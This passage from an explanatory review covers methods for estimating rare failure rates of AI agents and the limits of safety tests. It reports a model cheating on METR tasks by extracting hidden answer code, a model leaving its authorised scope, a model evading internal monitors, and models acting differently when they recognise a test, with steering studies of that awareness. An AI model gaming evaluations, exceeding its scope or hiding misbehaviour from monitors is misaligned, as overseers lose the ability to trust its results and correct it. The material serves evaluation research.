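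A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Sometimes a later query produced the keyword more than half the time, although no test query had. The method predicted 75 per cent of these cases. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act.

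All of this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the forecasts cover growth in the number of queries but not a new kind of user or an attacker who adapts. The forecasts extended over at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion means multiplying the exponent six times, once for each tenfold increase, by a factor estimated from ten points. The case for a Gumbel pattern rests on the fit itself and on an analogy with the regular way models improve in training. When the team plotted the values from repeated sampling, many but not all of the curves approached a straight line.

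### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability from an altered model that fails more often. Suppose the office agent deletes a wanted file once in a million runs of some task, and an altered version does so once in a hundred. If the alteration makes every failing answer 10,000 times as likely, each failure counts as 0.0001. When 10,000 runs of the altered version produce 100 deletions, the estimate for the original is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to find 100 deletions.

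In general, the alteration makes some failing answers more likely than others, so each needs its own weight. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability that the altered model does. With $N$ answers from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i)$$

where $\Phi(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Software can calculate $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ from the models' token probabilities.

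The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can. This guarantee is weak in practice, because the errors cancel only over many tests and a developer will run only one. Suppose half the agent's deletions happen because it misreads a date and half because it runs a clean-up script on the wrong folder. The altered version misreads the date in one run in 100 but runs the script on the wrong folder only once in 100 million. A date failure then counts as 0.00005 and a script failure as 50. A test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no script failures, so the estimate will be half the true rate. About one such test in 10,000 will contain a script failure, and its estimate will be about 5,000 times too high. If the script caused 99 per cent of deletions, the estimate would usually be a hundred times too low, and nothing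 in the results would suggest a problem.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If $\mu$ is the true failure probability and $r$ the share of altered runs that fail, then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

$\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failing answers. It is zero if the alteration raises them all by the same factor. With $r$ at 0.01, $\chi^2$ at zero and 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 10 per cent of the true rate. In the example with the script, $\chi^2$ is about 250,000 and the standard error is 50 times the true rate, although the altered model fails just as often.

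Longer answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for every token. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 per cent higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton brought these methods to language models in 2024 with a deliberately simple problem. They wanted to estimate how often a very small model, given random tokens as input, would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the problem in detail. Wu and Hilton found the answers by running more than four billion inputs from each of eight distributions, then tested methods that were allowed far fewer runs.

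Some methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that trigger the target token. For the rarest tokens, the search often found none, so the estimate was zero. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 1,000 recordings into a million combinations. This avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to estimate too high.

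### Changing the model's weights

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model until the failure becomes common. A yes-or-no test for failure provides too little signal to train on at first, because almost every run is a "no". The method therefore also needs a substitute signal that software can calculate for any answer. In one of their examples, the failure is an agent gaining higher permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command. The signal could be the probability of the delete command alone, since the failure can't happen without it.

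A signal that also rewards some harmless answers wastes runs. A signal that leaves out a route to failure is worse, because the altered model may then almost never take that route. The training includes a penalty to discourage the model from concentrating on a few failing answers, and the strength of the penalty depends on how uneven the weights in recent runs were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these weights can't reveal a route that no run has taken.

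The method was tested on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of repeated estimates, each using 128 samples, fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value, on average. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated at anywhere between one in 1.6 billion and one in 6 million. That range is wide, but 128 samples from the original model would almost certainly not have included the event at all.

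*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by using umbrella sampling, a technique from physics and chemistry. It pools answers from several altered distributions, some close to the original and some far from it. The paper uses this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, produces one that is very hard to read. The software cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, and it found no examples of those with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. A search that makes one small change at a time can have trouble moving between very different routes to failure.

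### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods divide a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{reach level } k \mid \text{reached level } k-1)$$

If there are nine levels and a tenth of the runs that reach each level pass it, one run in a billion passes all nine. At each level, the method replaces the runs that fell short with varied copies of those that passed, so that enough runs continue to estimate the fraction that pass the next level.

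Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets the levels as it runs, to Wu and Hilton's problem. They vary the model's final activations instead of the text because software can make small changes to numbers but not to words. The method scores each of 2,000 activations by how far the target token is behind the leading one. In each round it keeps the best 40 per cent, replaces the rest with copies of them, and moves all of them at random without letting any fall below the current level. It takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion.

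On models of one, two and four layers, for target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, splitting's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more. In repeated runs, the standard deviation of the error across target tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude for splitting, depending on the model and the inputs, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long.

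The method needs a formula for how likely each activation is, and extreme activations matter most. Some of the worst errors came from wrongly assuming that activations follow a bell curve. On the hardest type of input, this assumption made 11 of 12 estimates at least a thousand times too low. A formula that made extremes more likely reduced the number of such errors to one or none. The method's random moves can also produce activations that no real text would, so it may count failures that cannot happen.

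*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the text itself, and the original model still generates every token. Suppose the office agent begins 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few dozen tokens, the method pauses and groups the answers by how likely each seems to end in failure. Say 98 look harmless and 2 look suspicious. The method then continues with 50 answers from each group. The harmless group has a total weight of 0.98, so each of its 50 answers now weighs 0.0196. The two suspicious answers are copied until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of these end in a deletion and none of the harmless-looking ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent. Repeating the grouping and copying a few more times would bring the smallest weights below one in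 a million.

The estimate is right on average no matter how the method sorts the answers, because each group keeps its total weight. Poor sorting makes the method less efficient, but it can't produce the enormous weights of the script example. A failure that starts from a harmless-looking answer counts as 0.0196 instead of 0.01, so the method is about half as likely to find it as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues sort the answers using signals inside the model, which can indicate early whether an answer will turn out to be unsafe. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

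The weighted answers also remain usable if the definition of the failure later changes. A model altered to make one failure common may hardly ever produce the newly defined one. This could matter for a standard, since drafters may well revise what counts as an unrequested deletion after the first tests.

### Running safety training backwards

A developer who has trained a failure out of a model usually still has the earlier version. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the two versions to bring the failure back. Let $p_M(u)$ be the probability that the earlier version gives to the next token $u$, and $p_N(u)$ the probability after safety training. The amplified model uses

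$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\ln p_M(u)-\ln p_N(u)] - \ln Z_\alpha$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier version. Positive values exaggerate whatever the training suppressed.

In their main example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The researchers had trained it to write a comparison that always takes the same time. A run fails if the model writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contain no failure, but with $\alpha$ at 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

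The method picks this value of $\alpha$ without checking any answers for failures. It measures how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from the earlier version's, and uses this to find a point where failures should be common but their rate hasn't started to level off. It then checks one batch of answers for failures, uses the token probabilities of the failing answers to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, and extrapolates to lower values of $\alpha$. If the rate fell by a factor of 5.5 for each unit of $\alpha$ (an invented figure), going from 4.5 to −1 would reduce it from 12 per cent to about 1 in 100,000. If that factor were 10 per cent larger, the estimate would be about 1.7 times smaller.

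The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes a single form. For longer functions, the failure takes several forms that the amplified model doesn't always reproduce, which is the same problem as in the script example. Importance sampling sometimes made large errors on these functions, and following the slope avoided them.

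Of the method's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. It estimated probabilities as low as about 1 in 100,000 using at most about 1,000 checked answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Its errors were much smaller than those of iterative unalignment, but the failures it estimated were also far less rare.

### Checking a number nobody can observe

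Ordinary measures of error work badly for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in 100,000 has a squared error 81 times that of an estimate of zero, so squared error favours a method that found no failures. Measuring the error in orders of magnitude fixes this, but an estimate of zero then has an infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to guess too low. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, the loss is

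$$L = q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in the amplified model) sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The factor in front makes an estimate that is ten times too high cost nearly the same whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who is unsure of the true rate gets the lowest expected loss by reporting an honest best estimate. Ignoring the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$, it works out as follows:

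| Setting | Loss if ten times too low | Loss if ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of estimation methods. On the one-layer model with $\alpha$ at 1.5, multilevel splitting had an average loss of 17 and QLD had 67. With $\alpha$ at 2, splitting had 670 and QLD had 8, because the higher $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more heavily and QLD tends to overestimate. A standard that compared estimation methods would have to fix $\alpha$ beforehand, or developers could pick the value that favors their method.

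The "true" values can themselves be imprecise, because they come from counting rare events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in four billion runs, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with $\alpha$ at 1.5.

A scoring rule requires the true answer, so testers can use it to check a method on known rates but not to check an estimate of a rate that nobody has measured. They can instead try the method on similar but more common failures, as Reichherzer and colleagues did, and hope that it stays accurate for rarer ones. They can also apply methods with different weaknesses to the same failure. Agreement would be mildly reassuring, though both methods could have missed the same way for the failure to happen. Jones and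 colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, because a rise in the highest elicitation probability could warn a developer before the failure occurs.

### What the methods need

All of these methods require someone to name the failure first, so they don't help with failure modes that nobody has thought of. Software must also recognise the failure reliably, and importance sampling can be very sensitive to false alarms. In the first example, a real deletion counts as 0.0001. An ordinary answer that the judge wrongly flags as a deletion counts as about 1, because the altered model was roughly as likely to write it as the original model was. One such mistake in 10,000 runs raises the estimate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Reichherzer and colleagues could detect an insecure comparison with a program that analyses the structure of the code, but no program of that kind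 can tell whether an employee still wanted a file.

The results also apply only to the inputs tested. Yang, Liu and Dorman and their colleagues all estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt, while the office agent gets 200,000 different tasks a day. Dorman and colleagues suggest making precise estimates for a few prompts and extending them with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. That would still require the few prompts to be a fair sample of future prompts.

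Most of the tests involved small models or short outputs, such as a single token or a line of code. Jones and colleagues studied models that Anthropic sold, but mainly through one fixed sentence per topic. An office task with 50 actions might run to 5,000 tokens. At that length, a 0.2 per cent difference per token between the original and the altered model could give an answer a weight of more than 20,000.

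An outside assessor would also need more access than a customer has. Iterative unalignment requires the model's weights, Liu and colleagues' sorting method uses its internal signals, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. If a developer lets assessors see only the agent's answers, they can't use any of these methods and have to count failures in ordinary runs instead.

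## When test results do not carry over to use

A count of failures in ordinary runs describes the test, while a standard is concerned with what happens in use. Validity is the extent to which a result supports the claim people base on it. Precision is how little the result would change if testers repeated the same test. For a measured failure rate $\hat p$, the error has two parts:

$$\hat p - p_{\text{use}} = (\hat p - p_{\text{test}}) + (p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{use}})$$

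More test runs shrink the first bracket but not the second.

The office agent in the earlier example deletes wanted files only in shared folders, where it does so in 1 in 100 tasks. Shared folders account for a tenth of its tasks in use, so its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If they made up only a hundredth of the test, ten million test tasks would produce about 1,000 failures, or 1 in 10,000, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000. Another ten million test tasks would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

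### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators have a problem social scientists know well. "Democracy" and "unsafe" both mean different things to different people, and nobody can measure either directly. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels. For unsafe actions by the office agent, with invented results, it could look like this:

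| Level | Unsafe action by an office agent |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by it, from lost contracts and leaked salaries to rude emails |
| Systematised concept | The agent deletes a file or sends a message that no instruction from its user covers. Two indicators: the number of such deletions and the number of such messages |
| Measurement instrument | A program that lists every deletion and message in the logs, guidelines for the reviewers who compare them with the instructions, and a rule that a task fails if either number is above zero |
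| Measurement | 12 failures in 10,000 tasks from one company's March logs |

The second row leaves out rude emails. Employees and lawyers can argue about that choice without knowing how the logs work, which is why Wallach and colleagues want to keep this debate separate from the technical one. If the definition appears only in the reviewers' guidelines, most of the people it affects will never see it.

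The last row also depends on which population is sampled and how, since one company's logs from March may not represent use at a law firm in December. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues) extends the framework to require evaluators to define the contexts of interest and the metric as carefully as the concept.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, and several are easy to apply here. Content validity would be poor if the log program missed files that the agent overwrote with blank pages. For convergent validity, the count should roughly agree with another measure of the same thing, such as employees' requests to restore files. For discriminant validity, the count should not simply track how often the agent deletes anything, because otherwise an agent that ignores requests to delete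 files would look safe. Predictive validity is the hardest to show before release, because it requires that agents with better test scores lose fewer files in use.

### A scoring rule that decides the result

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such runs:

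| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The model and its answers are the same in all three rows. The interval for METR's usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates. If a standard set stricter duties for models with a horizon above 24 hours, one line of the scoring instructions would determine whether those duties applied to GPT-5.6 Sol.

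The three rules measure different things. An employer who wants finished work should not give credit for an answer the agent copied from the answer key, which supports counting the run as a failure, as in the first row. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low as a measure of ability. Counting the run as a success partly measures how many loopholes the test has. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

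### Tasks that differ from real work

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, which also concerns models leaving their assigned scope when the work gets hard. Either test alone would have misled a buyer who took it as a general measure of staying in scope.

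If testers know how real tasks divide into groups, they can correct for an unrepresentative mix by weighting the failure rate in each group $k$ by its share $w_k$ of real use:

$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

For the shared folders, this gives 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0, or 1 in 1,000, which is the real rate. The correction can't help with a group that the test left out. It also assumes that tasks within a group are alike, but a shared folder in the test may be much tidier than one that 40 people have used since 2015.

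Testers can also replay real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. That sample is realistic for software engineers at OpenAI but is little help in predicting how a model will handle a solicitor's contracts. Some test sets are unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two models, but it can't provide the number for a clause about failures per task.

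### Test items seen in training

A model that saw a test question in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can hide failures in a safety test. Suppose 80 of 100 test scenarios have been on the internet for a year, and the agent has learned to behave well on those 80. If it fails on 5 per cent of unfamiliar scenarios, the test will show a failure rate of 1 per cent.

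Answers can also leak during a test. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, but some of its answers are now online too. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detector flagged solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. In the multi-agent set-up, the detector flagged 11 problems. Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked and the model still solved 8, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Marking all 11 as wrong, as Anthropic did with 3 flagged solutions in the single-agent set-up, would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points. Both effects are small, but they include only the leaks that the detector caught.

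The simplest remedy is to test models on new questions. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software weaknesses into working attacks, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because training on historical weaknesses might have affected such scores, OpenAI built a new version of the test from weaknesses dated June to August 2026. The next model may well have been trained on those weaknesses too, so testers have to keep writing new questions.

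Evaluators can also keep the questions secret. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. And if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the questions have to pass through those servers at least once.

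### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. If testers do it badly, they can wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the size of this error for models' ability to tell a test from real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model those same questions. Li and colleagues instead picked the best set of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The fixed set understated ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the change, and nobody could have known beforehand which models would gain.

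Choosing the best prompt creates the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on the same 20 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent with each prompt. The luckiest prompt will usually score 15 or 16 out of 20. Li and colleagues searched more than 21,000 combinations of questions, so they chose one using a fifth of their data and checked it on the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide published in July 2026, calls failing to separate tuning data from test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, a handful for early exploration, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result.

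Even a careful search for prompts gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, because a better prompt may exist. The search would also fail if the model deliberately underperformed.

### A model without the rest of its system

Tests usually understate what can go wrong when the model runs without its tools, and overstate it when the model runs without its filters. Sol's 48 per cent in OpenAI's scope test came from runs without the product's safeguards, so customers should see a lower rate. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports most results on harmful requests from tests run without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, but its results for users under 18 come from tests with that age group's protections in place.

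A product's rate of harmful answers can be calculated from separate tests of its model and filter only if the filter catches the same share of this model's harmful answers as it did in its own test. If the model gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of requests and the filter catches 90 per cent of those answers, the product should let through harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of requests. More will get through if both the model and the filter have trouble with the same kind of request, such as requests in Welsh.

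Testing the complete system avoids this guess, but each customer may have a different system. An office agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible tool combinations, and different instructions add more variation. A tester can try the most common combinations and the most powerful one, but a company using another combination won't know whether the results apply.

### Updates after the test

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested an open model, Olmo3-32B, at successive stages of its training. They counted how often its answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test contained any sign that it recognised a test. The figure rose from 3.8 per cent to 6.1 per cent over the last stage, which trains the model to reason at length. A developer who ran the same kind of training after a safety test would release a slightly different model from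 the one it tested.

Testers can repeat their tests after every update to check whether the results still hold, but they need many tasks to detect a small change in how often a rare failure occurs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 1,000 tasks, they need about 23,500 tasks with each version.

A model can also change without any training. The network's guide warns that providers may serve the same model with less precise arithmetic, a shorter memory or a faulty configuration, and that average scores may not reveal the difference. Comparisons over time can also involve different versions of a model. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from the values published at launch.

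### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes test results misleading if the model then behaves differently than it would in use. Li and colleagues point out that a test can make such a model look either safer or less safe than it is. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has concluded that a simulation can't hurt anyone.

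Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test runs and never suspects a test in real use. If it fails at rate $p_{\text{u}}$ when unsuspecting and $p_{\text{s}}$ when it suspects a test, then

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_{\text{s}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{u}}, \qquad p_{\text{use}} = p_{\text{u}}$$

In the worst case for a safety test, the model never fails when it suspects it is being tested, so $p_{\text{s}}$ is zero and the real rate is $p_{\text{test}}/(1-a)$. If the model suspects a test in 41 per cent of runs, the test understates the real rate by a factor of 1.7, and at 95 per cent the factor is 20. A test with no failures is weakened in the same way, because only the runs in which the model suspected nothing count as evidence. The formula assumes that the model is as likely to recognise a test when the scenario tempts it to misbehave as when the scenario is dull, which is doubtful, since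 a folder of unguarded secrets looks like a trap.

Researchers estimate $a$ in several ways, and the results don't agree well. The easiest is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, against 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors. The news site Forkast attributes to Apollo Research a rate of 41.1 per cent of samples for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. That figure is second-hand, and the tests behind these rates differ, so they show a trend only loosely. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict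 on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. But the limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The results also depend on the choice of records. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models, and the identity of the writer explained 11 per cent of the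 variation in scores.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the signal there. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's activations $a(x)$:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right]$$

The further a new prompt's activations point along $v$, the more the prompt resembles real use. At the best layer, this measure separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models studied. But it was little better than a random direction at predicting which answers would mention a test. Such answers were rare, making up between 0.2 and 6.1 per cent depending on the model. Counting these remarks and reading activations therefore can't replace each other. *Evaluation Awareness*,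 hugobowne's third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an awareness rate of about 29 per cent from internal measurements and suggests relying more on the other 71 per cent of audit scenarios. That is sensible, provided those aren't simply the scenarios with less temptation.

### Changing the awareness and observing the behaviour

None of these rates shows that awareness affects behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers add or subtract a direction like $v$ while the model runs, a method called steering. Steering has worked on a model whose awareness was already known to affect its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered it to behave in tests as it did with real users. *A Model Organism for Studying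 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that uses a harmless behaviour, in which the model adds type labels to its Python code only in tests.

Suppressing commercial models' awareness of being tested has so far had mostly modest effects on their behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that when Anthropic did this to the model, it cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and little else changed. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points to a graph for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content greatly reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. Mythos Preview also cooperated more with misuse when steered this way, but its rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier, unsteered models. Anthropic also found only modest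 behavioural effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but still called awareness a trend worth watching.

Anthropic itself raises another interpretation of the Opus 4.6 result. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, and it might run the same check on a real criminal's request. In that case, steering removes a defence that would also work in real use, so the steered test overstates the danger.

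*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a study of the open model Qwen3-32B, suggests that the kind of awareness also matters. It separates the model's remarks that a user is testing its skill at following instructions from its remarks that a user is testing its limits. Under every steering condition in the study, the model complied with dangerous requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. Reducing the total number of remarks could therefore fail to reduce the kind that matters for safety.

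The evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. But the AI research company Goodfire and UK AISI found, in work that Bharadwaj summarises, that awareness of being tested inflates measured safety in open models. Together, these findings justify correcting test results but don't show how large the correction should be.

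More realistic tests should help, though a lack of realism may not be what lets models recognize a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario, and that deleting instructions that made the model reflect on its own situation eliminated this awareness. Deleting them is an easy fix if the model would not receive such instructions in real use. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and too much of it damages the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths.

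### What evaluators agree on

The international network behind the July guide has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. An earlier note, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, reports that members had agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and match the test to its purpose, which may be to measure a system's best or ordinary performance.

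The July guide tells evaluators to define what they measure and what they leave out, and to record every setting and whether safeguards were on. They should compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample and read transcripts for cheating. They should also report any remarks the model makes about being tested alongside the results. A model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and the guide calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open research question.

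It would be a poor guide to testing the office agent for unrequested deletions, though. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, red teaming, or how to interpret results. Some of its practices still apply, but the evidence needed for a deletion clause falls under several of these exclusions.

The earlier note leaves open how to test whole systems rather than models, whether every test needs a theory of how the measured property leads to harm, and what evaluators with little money should do first. NIST's list of unanswered questions, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* by Keller, Steed and Bergman, includes how well tests before release predict function, risk and impact afterwards. Someone drafting a standard would need that answer before treating a test score as evidence about how a system performs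 in use.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures $p_{\text{use}}$ directly. The users, folders and permissions are real, and a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Monitoring can also show how often people recover from a failure, whether the rate changes after an update, and failure modes that no tester thought of. It also covers many tasks. In the company where the agent gets 200,000 tasks a day, 3 million tasks take 15 days, and if none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million.

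These figures depend on the monitor noticing failures. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it is used with tools, but found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release can't establish whether such a model misbehaves less or just hides it better, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

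Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened. Suppose the agent deletes a contract once every five days, the monitor notices half of these deletions, and a repair takes 30 days after the first alert. On average, the company will lose two contracts by the first alert and six more before the repair is finished. Many companies could tolerate losing eight contracts, but even one failure would be too many if it gave someone detailed help with a biological weapon.

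A developer can limit the damage by releasing a system to a few users first, but evidence then accumulates more slowly. If only 1 per cent of the company's employees have the agent, those 3 million tasks would take more than four years.

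## Testing against an adversary who adapts

Monitoring counts failures on whatever work people happen to give a system, but an attacker chooses what to send it. Adversarial robustness is how well a system performs on the worst input that a given attacker can find, and an average failure rate says nothing about it. If $D(x)$ is the share of ordinary inputs of kind $x$, and $p(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on one of them, then

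$$\text{average failure rate} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{x \in A} p(x)$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs the attacker can find. The mix of ordinary inputs doesn't appear in the second formula at all.

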